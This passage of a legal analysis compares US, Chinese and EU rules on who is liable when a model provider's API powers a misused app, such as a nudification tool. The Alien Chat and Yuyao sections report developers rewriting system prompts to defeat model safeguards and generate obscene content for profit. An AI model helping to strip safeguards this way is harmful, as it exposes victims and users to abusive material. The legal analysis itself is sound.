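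The usual reply is that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company is *wilfully blind* if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider that told its staff not to open complaints about a suspicious app could meet that test, but one that deletes every customer's logs for privacy reasons probably wouldn't, so this is only a partial answer to the objection. Lyons defends *Cox* on other grounds, arguing that users who break the law should be mainly responsible and that the threat of massive damages could deter useful technology.

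Checking for misuse can also help a company in court. Thomas cited Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged piracy, while Grokster's failure to filter infringing files had counted against it. A provider that doesn't know about misuse can still be liable for negligence if a reasonable company would have discovered it. But the risk is lower when the likely victims, like the classmate, suffer only emotional harm.

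## How are US lawmakers dividing responsibility?

Judges have had to apply older rules about publishers, products and accomplices to API misuse, but legislators can write new ones. Some of the measures passed or proposed so far expand companies' liability, and others limit it. Minnesota made companies liable for fake nudes whether or not they had been careless, while the White House wants Congress to stop states from holding model providers liable for other people's crimes. In most of these laws and proposals, "developer" means the model provider and "deployer" means a firm that builds on the model.

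| Law or proposal | What it would mean for the model provider in the photo-app example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Probably liable, even if it took care | On hold since 2 October while xAI appeals |
| Texas's nudification law | Liable only if it knew, and perhaps not covered at all | Law since 2025 |
| White House framework | Safe from most state claims over the misuse, unless the claim counts as one about design or child safety | Recommendation to Congress |
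| Illinois SB 3444 | No effect, because the harm is too small | Bill; experts expected it to fail |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Possibly liable for a child's severe distress | Bill |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable if the model's design was defective | Bill; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| California's AB 316 | Can't blame the model's autonomy, but can still blame the app's maker and the pupil | In force |

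### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's House File 1606, which legislators passed by 197 votes to one, took effect on 1 August 2026. The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let users nudify images or videos with the service, and must not nudify them on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise a service that does either.

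*Nudifying* a picture means altering or generating it to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted, so a crude cartoon does not count. The law exempts services whose output a human creator must shape with substantial technological or artistic skill. The maker of an image editor therefore does not break this law when a user paints a fake nude by hand, though the user may break other laws.

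The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If the photo app produced 40 such pictures, the maximum would be $20 million. The penalties fund services for crime victims in general. The people in the pictures can sue separately for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

Those losses include mental anguish. A court that valued the classmate's distress at $50,000 could therefore award her $150,000 before any punitive damages. She would also avoid negligence law's limits on claims for emotional injury. Unlike under Masha's Law, she wouldn't have to prove that the company knew about her picture.

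xAI complains that liability depends only on whether a user managed to create a forbidden image, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The statute has no exception for a company that tried hard to prevent it. A provider whose filter a determined user defeated could still argue that it did not "allow" the misuse. But the word "allow" appears only in the first prohibition. The second, on nudifying a picture for a user, omits it, and the company whose servers generate the picture is the one most likely to break that part.

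### Does the ban reach a model behind someone else's app?

The statute doesn't mention APIs or define "user", so a court would have to decide whether it covers a model provider that never deals with the person making the picture. Based on the wording, it probably does, because the provider owns and controls the service that undresses the person in the picture, even though the app's maker owns the app. The provider arguably breaks the first prohibition by letting the app's maker, who is a user of the API, generate the picture. It arguably breaks the second by generating the picture for the pupil. The text doesn't limit liability to one company, so a victim could sue both.

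The provider could argue that legislators had consumer products in mind. Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, told a committee about apps available in nearly every app store. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House, mainly covers websites, apps and programs, not the underlying models. A judge might also hesitate to impose such large penalties on a company two steps away from the wrongdoer.

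However, "other service" is a broad phrase, and the state describes the law broadly. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the ban concerns whether a technical tool can have a certain feature and whether a company can provide such a tool to others. That description fits an image API as well as it fits a chatbot.

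Calling an API takes some programming, so the provider might claim the exemption for skilled work. This argument looks weak, because the skill has to go into shaping the output, and here the maker wrote a short instruction and the pupil uploaded a photograph. A company that publishes a model's weights has a better argument, since a person who downloads a general model and trains it to make nudes may well need real skill. The ban could be stricter for API providers than for publishers of weights, although API providers are the ones that can detect misuse and stop it.

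SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors in a stock-market filing that it may lack insight into, or control over, what third parties do with its AI. In a negligence case, a provider might cite that limitation to explain why it missed an abusive customer, but the limitation would be no excuse under the Minnesota ban. The provider could still claim Section 230 immunity, which the statute expressly does not affect, but it would have to overcome the reasoning in *Bouck*.

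### *xAI v. Ellison*

xAI's First Amendment suit against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, began on 27 July 2026. The company does not dispute that the state may ban the distribution of fake nudes without the subject's consent, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*. It objects that the law covers far more, including pictures whose subjects agreed to them and body parts that people routinely show in public. There is something in this. The Attorney General's Office accepts that the ban applies when AI takes a fully clothed person and depicts them in a Speedo.

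xAI also objects to liability without fault, which it fears will deter companies that forbid nudification and enforce their own rules. In its complaint it counted 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026 alone. The state's lawyers turned these figures against it, as evidence that existing laws had not stopped the flood. The figures can't settle the argument, because they show how much xAI caught but not how much it missed.

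The state defends the law mainly by arguing that it regulates a feature of a tool and leaves people free to express the same ideas by other means. Existing laws mostly deal with pictures after someone has made them, and many victims never learn who made them. The state says consenting adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take them, but that doesn't help an actor who would prefer a fake.

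Judge Donovan Frank has twice refused to block the law but has not decided who is right. On 31 July, he denied xAI's emergency motion to block it before it took effect, because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law (Frank, 2026). On 4 September, he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement until the case ended. To get one, a company normally has to show *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that a later award of money can't put right.

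Frank reasoned that xAI would have acted sooner if it had genuinely feared such harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) notes that xAI had by then switched the feature off for users in Minnesota. MPR News (2026) reported that Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. He has also postponed the state's request to dismiss the suit, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the case tracker AI Challenge Watch.

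A few days later Frank declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St Louis, then suspended it on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals judges usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it gives other companies no reasoning to rely on.

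The order may not protect every company from every suit. xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement against xAI itself, and the attorney general is the only defendant. A victim who sues a company for damages is not a party to xAI's case and could argue that she can still sue. The company would then raise the same constitutional objections in its defence.

### Laws that require knowledge or notice

Texas chose a narrower rule in 2025. As Levy and Ortutay explain, the owner of a website or app is liable to the person in a nudified image if the owner knew the person had not consented, or failed to take the image down promptly after hearing about it. A model provider that had never heard of the photo app would probably escape liability, even if a court treated the provider as an owner. If the provider had ignored twelve earlier complaints, the classmate could at least argue that it knew.

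The removal duty in the federal Take It Down Act also has little effect on a company that displays no images. The Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them on request, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The classmate could use it to get her picture off a social network, but it gives her no claim against the company whose model made the picture.

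California's AB 621, a 2025 statute on deepfake pornography, suits API access better. It covers companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. If a supplier receives evidence about such a service and is still supplying it 30 days later, the law presumes that the supplier is helping knowingly. A victim who found out which model an app used could therefore put the model's provider on notice with a letter. This avoids one difficulty with *Cox* and *Smith & Wesson*, where knowledge followed by inaction was not enough for liability, but it does little for an app's first victims.

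### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations that will not be binding unless Congress enacts them. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026), one recommendation is that states should not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The framework would replace conflicting state laws on AI development with a single national standard, but states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

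The recommendation fits US law, which generally does not make companies pay for other people's wrongs. A model provider also serves the whole country through one API, so following fifty different state liability rules would be expensive.

In the photo-app example, the app's maker and the pupil are both third parties, and both may have broken the law. Read literally, the rule would block most state-law claims against the model provider over their actions. The classmate's federal claims would survive, because the rule restricts only the states. She could also argue that she is suing over the provider's own failure to install a filter.

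Tran thinks this line between design and misuse will be hard to maintain. A model's output depends on both how the company designed it and what the user asked for, so lawyers can often describe the same failure as either a design flaw or misuse. Some duties are easy to classify. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis, and an operator without any breaks the law regardless of what its users do. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards is harder to classify, because the company may fail in this duty only because users found a new way around the safeguards.

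A company facing a duty of the second kind would argue that the state was punishing it for its users' behaviour. Tran expects states to respond by writing narrow, specific requirements, which might make the laws clearer or might stop states from dealing with harms nobody predicted.

In the dispute over the Minnesota ban, the state calls the law a rule about a product's features, while xAI calls it liability for what users do. Both descriptions are partly right, because the law forbids companies to offer a feature but counts violations by what users do with it. If Congress adopted the White House's wording unchanged, judges would have to choose between the two descriptions. Congress could prevent much of that litigation by listing the safeguards that states may still require, such as filters on finished images.

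### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois in 2026, which Munis (2026) describes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield companies that build the most advanced models from liability when AI causes death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, including through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety plan, but the bill has no means of enforcing one.

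Suppose a start-up builds a chemistry tutor on a large provider's API, and criminals use the tutor to make a poison. If the poison kills 90 people and injures nobody else, the bill doesn't apply, and the families can sue the provider for ordinary negligence. If it kills 110, the families have to prove recklessness, which generally means that the provider knew of a serious risk and ignored it, so the provider could owe less after the larger disaster. The bill wouldn't protect the start-up, which didn't train an advanced model, but the start-up couldn't afford to compensate 110 families.

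OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators elsewhere draft stricter bills, said the bill would give companies near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

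The critics have the stronger argument. A company might reasonably ask for a limit on damages that could bankrupt it, but SB 3444 would entirely remove its liability for carelessness in the case of the harms it is most important for a safety plan to prevent.

SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would require model providers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Companies would also be liable if their model caused a child severe emotional distress, bodily injury or death, including by self-harm.

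The classmate's injury is emotional distress, so this last provision could give her the claim that negligence law may deny her. SB 3444 would not help or hurt her, because its threshold is a hundred people and she is one. Under SB 3261, she would still have to persuade a court that the model "caused" her distress, even though the pupil chose her photograph and spread the picture. The provision more obviously fits a child who comes to harm after talking to a chatbot.

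Experts told Munis in April 2026 that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The bill will lapse if the Illinois legislature doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, settling the question *Garcia* left to other courts. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and defects that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill counts emotional distress as a harm, so the classmate would not need a physical injury to sue.

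A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. For example, a retailer that added an image model to its website and used it as intended would normally not have to pay for a flaw in the model. The maker of the photo app would be liable because it deliberately used the model to undress people. The model provider could also be liable if a victim showed that the design was defective for a use the provider should have foreseen.

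The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers. This might invalidate the twelve-month caps in current API contracts. If it did, model providers would bear more of the cost of their own design mistakes and would probably charge downstream developers more for access.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much more modest. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a model provider's chatbot unexpectedly urged a child to hurt himself, for example, the provider couldn't use that defence. The law preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a misuse case, the provider can therefore still argue that its customer was at fault, as it will.

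### Anthropic's draft and the new Congress

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

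Those terms concern dangerous models, not compensation for someone like the classmate, but a clause that would override some state laws could affect her. If Congress worded it broadly, it could remove state claims without replacing them with a federal one. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company opposed OpenAI's shield in Illinois, so the final wording will show how much state liability it is willing to accept.

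Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, and the AI LEAD Act would need a new lead sponsor alongside Hawley, because Durbin is retiring. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The White House wants to limit state liability, and many Democrats will want something for victims in return. A compromise might therefore combine federal design duties for model providers with a ban on some state claims. Because victims of API misuse could lose state claims, it would matter a great deal whether they could sue under the federal duties themselves or had to wait for a regulator to act.

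## What does China's content-producer rule demand of an API provider?

US judges are still working out whether a company creates what its model generates, but in 2023 Chinese regulators made any company that offers a generative AI service to the public responsible as the "producer" of its output. Read literally, the rule treats the company as if it had written the text or drawn the picture itself. Chinese courts have mostly not treated companies that way when victims have sued for compensation. The developers they have sent to prison built apps on existing models and rewrote the instructions to get round the safeguards.

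### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rule with six other government bodies in July 2023, and it took effect that August. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China (Article 2). A company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public is exempt. Article 9 makes "providers" responsible as producers of online information content, and Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through "programmable interfaces" (APIs). "Service provider" here means a provider in this Chinese legal sense, which is broader than "model provider" because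 it can include a firm that hasn't trained a model.

Under Article 14, a service provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending service, and must keep the records and report the user. American API contracts let the provider decide whether to suspend a user, but the Chinese state can penalise a service provider that finds misuse and does nothing.

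Article 11 of the Measures limits the record-keeping duty by forbidding service providers from illegally retaining inputs that identify a user.

### What "producer" means

The term *content producer* comes from CAC rules on online content that took effect in March 2020, before chatbots were widespread. It means an organisation or person who makes, copies or publishes online content. Producers must not make or spread banned material, such as obscenity or calls to overthrow the state. A separate category, the *content service platform*, covers websites that carry other people's material, which they must manage. If someone wrote an illegal post on a social network, the writer was the producer and the network was the platform.

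Under Article 9 of China's rule, an AI company is a content producer. American companies can argue nearly the opposite under Section 230, that they provide a neutral tool.

A producer's responsibility under the Measures is mainly regulatory. The Measures direct regulators to penalize violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Courts use the Civil Code to decide how much a service provider owes the victim of a fake picture and whether the victim has to prove carelessness, because the Measures don't address either question.

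### How the final text differs from the draft

The CAC's April 2023 proposal, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (AGORA, 2023), was considerably tougher. It covered research and development as well as public services. It required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. After finding forbidden output, a service provider would have had three months to retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat. The draft also set its own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

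The final version of the rule requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, sets no deadline for retraining and leaves fines to other laws. The law firm Han Kun (2023) highlights the rule's narrower scope, which excludes research and internal use.

Regulators also moved the reference to APIs from the sentence on the producer's responsibility to the definition of a service provider. In the draft, that responsibility expressly covered companies that help others generate content through an API. An API seller can still be responsible as a producer under the final text, because Article 9 applies to everyone who meets the definition of a service provider. But the seller can now also argue that the Measures don't cover it, since the final version applies only to services offered to the public.

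### Two service providers for one output

Suppose a Chinese company sells API access to its language model, and a start-up uses it to build a homework app. The start-up is a service provider because its app generates text for the public. It is also a user of the model company's service, because Article 22 defines users to include organisations that generate content with a service. The model company may be a service provider too, because it supplies the service through an API. If the app writes an illegal pamphlet for a pupil, both companies could be its producer, and the Measures don't specify how to divide the responsibility.

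The model company could argue that it serves businesses and not the public. That would be reasonable for a company that sells to five banks under negotiated contracts, but it is much weaker for one that lets anybody open an account online. If every API seller could avoid the rule this way, the reference to programmable interfaces would have almost no effect.

Even if both companies are service providers, Article 14 applies to each company only when that company discovers illegal content or use. The start-up deals with the users and reads their complaints, so it will often have to act first. The model company has to do more if its own filters flag the account or a victim complains to it directly.

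### Filing and registration

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before the launch of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials have interpreted this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots and image generators open to the public.

A company with its own model *files* it by submitting test results and other documents to the local CAC office, and the national office makes the final decision. A developer whose app directly calls a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure and *register* the app with the local office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services, 238 of them added that year, and 105 registered apps or features.

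China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the filing tests in a technical document published in February 2024. It told companies to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and to aim for acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It also told developers who build public services on another company's model to use one that has been through filing. This makes the model company responsible for the most demanding tests and restricts which models Chinese apps can use.

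Under the CAC's rules, an app must also display the name and filing number of its model. This could help victims of a properly registered app complain to both its developer and the model's provider, but an app built for abuse probably won't be registered.

The regulator enforces its rules. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported that a recent CAC campaign had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. The figure counts products, not models, and doesn't separate those that lacked registration from those that broke other rules.

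### The Ultraman cases

Two of the first Chinese lawsuits over AI output concerned Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. In both, the company that held the Chinese licence to the character sued a platform whose users could generate pictures of him.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case on 8 February 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. The defendant's website had an image generator that produced pictures of Ultraman when given the character's name. The defendant called another firm's image model through an API rather than training its own, but the court still treated it as a service provider under the Interim Measures and found that it had itself infringed copyright.

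This looks like the strict reading, but the court also examined what the company had done wrong. The company had no complaints channel, didn't warn users about infringement and didn't label the pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded 10,000 yuan and told the company to filter prompts so that normal use would no longer produce Ultraman. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. The firm that had was not a defendant.

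The second platform, in Hangzhou, let users train *LoRA models*, small add-on files that let a general image model draw a particular subject. Users had made add-ons for Ultraman, and the platform displayed the results on its home page and under headings such as "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. The court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement, not for infringing copyright directly. It awarded the licensee 30,000 of the 300,000 yuan claimed, according to Hogan Lovells.

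The licensee appealed, but the Hangzhou Intermediate Court upheld the result on 30 December 2024. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the platform should have known about the infringing add-ons and had failed to take effective steps against them. This reasoning suggests that the judges did not regard the platform as the producer of every picture, since they would then have had little need to ask what it should have known.

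Chambers contrasts this with a Shanghai ruling from November 2025 about Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. The court held the user liable but not the platform, which had set up a complaints system and put copyright clauses in its user agreement. Those precautions are cheap, and if other courts accept them as sufficient, copyright owners will often be able to sue only the user.

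Courts have been less forgiving when the service itself is designed for an improper purpose. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) describes a case in which two companies offered AI tools that mass-produced fake product recommendations for a social network. The Hangzhou Intermediate Court ordered them to pay the network 100,000 yuan for unfair competition.

### A chatbot's false promise

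In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about universities for a sibling's application, and it gave the wrong location for a main campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reported.

The court ruled against him on every point. It held that a chatbot's promise doesn't bind the company that runs it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the chatbot also wasn't a product, so the strict liability rules for defective goods did not apply. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no single defined purpose to test its quality against, and that a company can't fully predict or control its answers. He therefore had to prove that the company was at fault and had caused him a real loss. Neither side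 appealed, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang.

The company had warned users about errors and used a technique that looks up documents before the model answers. The judges considered this reasonable care, since nobody can yet guarantee accurate answers. But they distinguished inaccurate information from information that the law forbids, for which they said a service provider has a strict duty to check its output. The company's win in a dispute about a campus address would therefore be of limited help to a model provider whose API generated child abuse images.

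The case also doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a model company and an app company, since the defendant both developed and operated the chatbot. Physical products may be different. A talking toy is an ordinary product, so its maker could still face strict liability if a defect hurt a child.

### The Supreme People's Court chooses fault

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The guidance isn't a statute, but judges are expected to follow it. Article 3 bases liability on fault unless a statute imposes strict liability or presumes fault. In judging fault, courts should consider how the company used AI, what it did to prevent harm and what was technically possible.

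Article 7 covers generated content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights. The victim notifies the service provider, giving preliminary evidence and her real identity. If the provider then fails to act promptly, for example by blocking further generation, it is liable for the harm. The provider is still liable for this failure if a user deliberately prompted the model to produce the content, but the user is liable too.

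The court borrowed this from the rule for websites that host other people's posts. In the CAC's terms, an AI company is a producer for regulatory purposes but gets something close to a platform's protection when a victim sues. Si Yanli, an official in the court's research office, defended the choice by saying that a company can't know in advance what users will type or review every result, but can act once somebody complains, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

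A company can't always wait for a complaint before acting, though. Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes an online service jointly and severally liable with a user if it knew or should have known about the user's wrongdoing and did not act. The guidance doesn't repeat that article, but the court's newspaper, 人民法院报, reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that judges may still apply it to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement. The newspaper also mentions a case in which a company was held liable after its AI falsely attributed a crime to someone, so courts don't always reach the same result as in the campus case, even for false statements.

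Copyright owners need only show that the AI generated the material and that it closely resembles their work. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, explains that a developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how its model works. The guidance ties liability for copying to each party's control and duty of care. Under Article 2, judges are to distinguish between general and specialised models and between open and closed ones. A model company could therefore argue that the maker of a specialised app had more control over what went wrong, but it could not easily claim that it had no control itself, since it runs the model.

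### Alien Chat

Criminal courts have been much tougher on app developers. Alien Chat, a companion app launched in 2023, let users talk to AI characters. Cao (2026) reported that the Shanghai company behind the app connected it to an overseas language model, and that prosecutors charged its developer and its operator. The company that made the model was not charged.

When police detained the pair in April 2024, Alien Chat had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. Its income from membership fees was more than 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000), according to ComplexDiscovery. Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

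The defendants had not typed those chats, so lawyers argued over what crime, if any, they had committed. In *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026) traces how the accusation changed. Police first investigated the app for illegal use of information networks, then detained one defendant for *producing* obscene material for profit. Prosecutors then brought a charge of *disseminating* it. In September 2025 the Xuhui District Court convicted both defendants of producing it, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

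One of the court's main reasons was that the defendants had written and revised the system prompt to break through the model's moral restrictions, which allowed it to keep producing obscene content. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate Court heard their appeal in January and May 2026. The judges adjourned the first hearing to consider calling experts on the technology. On 3 December they changed the offence to producing *and* disseminating obscene material but left both sentences unchanged.

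The defendants were convicted under the Criminal Law, not Article 9, though both refer to producing content. The first court's reasoning depended on what the defendants had done to the model, so a developer who left the safeguards in place and occasionally got an obscene answer would be in a very different position.

A second case supports this. A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, jailed six people who had built a service that generated pornographic chats and pictures, according to the newspaper Legal Daily's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报, 2026). Their leader had been a core AI programmer at a large games company. They rewrote system prompts to defeat a base model's safeguards, added ready-made characters and sold credits for pictures. Users generated more than 370,000 still images, though the service took in only $24,000. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years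 and ten months, and none of the defendants appealed.

The defendants had blamed their users, who chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a system the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. Judge Zhu Zhanglin added that generative models usually have safety filters and are not criminal tools in themselves. The defendants had turned a general tool into a specialised one. That reasoning protects a model provider with working filters, but it would give less protection to one that sold access to a model without any.

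### Do model companies have to police content?

On one view, China has made model companies police content for the state. They must test their models before launch, act on illegal output, report it, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. The wording of Article 9 also supports this view, because it does not excuse a company on the grounds that a user asked for the content.

Others consider the system lenient in practice. The Ultraman platforms paid the equivalent of a few thousand dollars, the Medusa platform paid nothing, and the highest court prefers a rule that lets companies wait for a complaint before acting. In the cases where a separate company had supplied the model, the defendant was the operator of the app or website.

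Both views are partly right, because regulators and courts do different jobs. A model company in China has a heavy duty to the state, both before launch and while its service is running, but a fairly light one to individual victims. Its greatest risk is probably that the CAC will refuse a filing or suspend the service, which would cost it far more than 30,000 yuan. An app developer also faces the regulator, and can go to prison for deliberately removing safeguards.

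The court cases are weaker evidence of leniency towards model companies than they might seem. A copyright owner naturally sues the website where the picture appeared, and Chinese prosecutors would have trouble reaching the overseas company behind Alien Chat's model. Chinese courts also choose which rulings to publicise. None of these judges had to decide whether a domestic company that only sold API access was liable for a customer's app. The wording of the Interim Measures allows such a company to be held liable, and so does Article 1197 if the company should have known about the infringement.

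### The photo app

Suppose the model provider is Chinese and the pupil and classmate live in mainland China. The app's advertisements would make its maker's purpose obvious, and officials had such products in mind when they wrote the new guidance. According to the state broadcaster's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (央视新闻, 2026), Si Yanli mentioned the trade in "one-click undress" software at the guidance's launch.

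The classmate has a strong claim against the pupil and the app's maker for violating her rights over her own image. Under the Civil Code, a child's guardians normally pay for harm the child causes, so the pupil's lack of money matters less than it might elsewhere. The classmate can also claim for serious emotional distress, even without a physical injury.

The Alien Chat and Yuyao rulings suggest that the app's maker could also face prosecution if it were in China and the pictures counted as obscene. Its hidden instruction does what the system prompts did in those cases. But the firm is abroad, so the authorities might only be able to block the app, which Article 20 of the Measures allows for foreign services that break Chinese rules.

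Her claim against the model provider depends largely on when it learned of the misuse. If no complaint or other sign had alerted the provider, it would probably owe her nothing for the first picture. If she then sends a notice with her name and a copy of the image, and the provider does nothing while the pupil makes ten more, it would be jointly and severally liable with the pupil for the additional harm. But she may not want to send the notice, since many people in her position would rather not give a company both their name and a fake nude.

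The API provider might reply that she should have notified the app's maker instead, because the maker is the service provider. Under the Measures' definition, that is a poor argument for a company that sells API access to anyone who signs up. She would still be wise to notify both companies if she can find out which model the app uses. She could also ask a court for an urgent order, because the new guidance lets judges direct AI service providers to act before a full trial.

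If twelve earlier victims had already complained, a new victim would not need to send her own notice. The provider would have known what the app was for, and under Article 1197 it could be liable with the wrongdoer for all her damages, including those from the first picture. Knowing about the abuse and failing to act would be enough for liability in China, while an American court might excuse the same provider because it had not intended the abuse.

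The CAC could act whether or not the classmate sued. Once the provider discovered the app, Article 14 would require it to deal with the account, keep the records and report the developer. If it didn't, the CAC could order corrections and, in a serious case, suspend the provider's service, but none of that would compensate the classmate.

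## What does the EU AI Act require of model providers and of developers who build on them?

Like China's Interim Measures, the EU's AI Act mainly creates regulatory duties and does not itself compensate victims. Regulators can fine a company that neglects these duties, or order its product off the market. The Act also sets out what each company in the supply chain must do, and when a downstream developer takes over duties from the company whose technology it uses.

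The Act distinguishes between an AI *model* and an AI *system*, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or an app. It calls any company that develops either one and offers it under its own name a "provider", according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text. The maker of the photo app is therefore a provider too. Here, "system provider" means a company that sells a finished AI system, usually the downstream developer. A *deployer* is a business or public body that uses a system, not someone who uses it privately.

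The Act also applies to foreign companies. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as on the EU market once customers there can reach it through an API. Suppose an American company sells API access to a developer in Singapore, which uses the model in an app it launches in France. The American company has to comply with the Act unless it has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU. If it has, the developer counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties, including describing training data it has probably never seen.

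### The basic duties of a model provider

These duties apply to *general-purpose AI models*. The Commission normally includes any model that generates text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation about how it built and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request
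- give developers who build on the model documentation about its abilities, limits, acceptable uses and technical requirements
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of having their work used
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

None of these duties requires the model provider to check what its customers do. A provider that gives the photo app's maker an accurate manual and a usage policy forbidding fake nudes has met the second duty, even if the maker ignores both.

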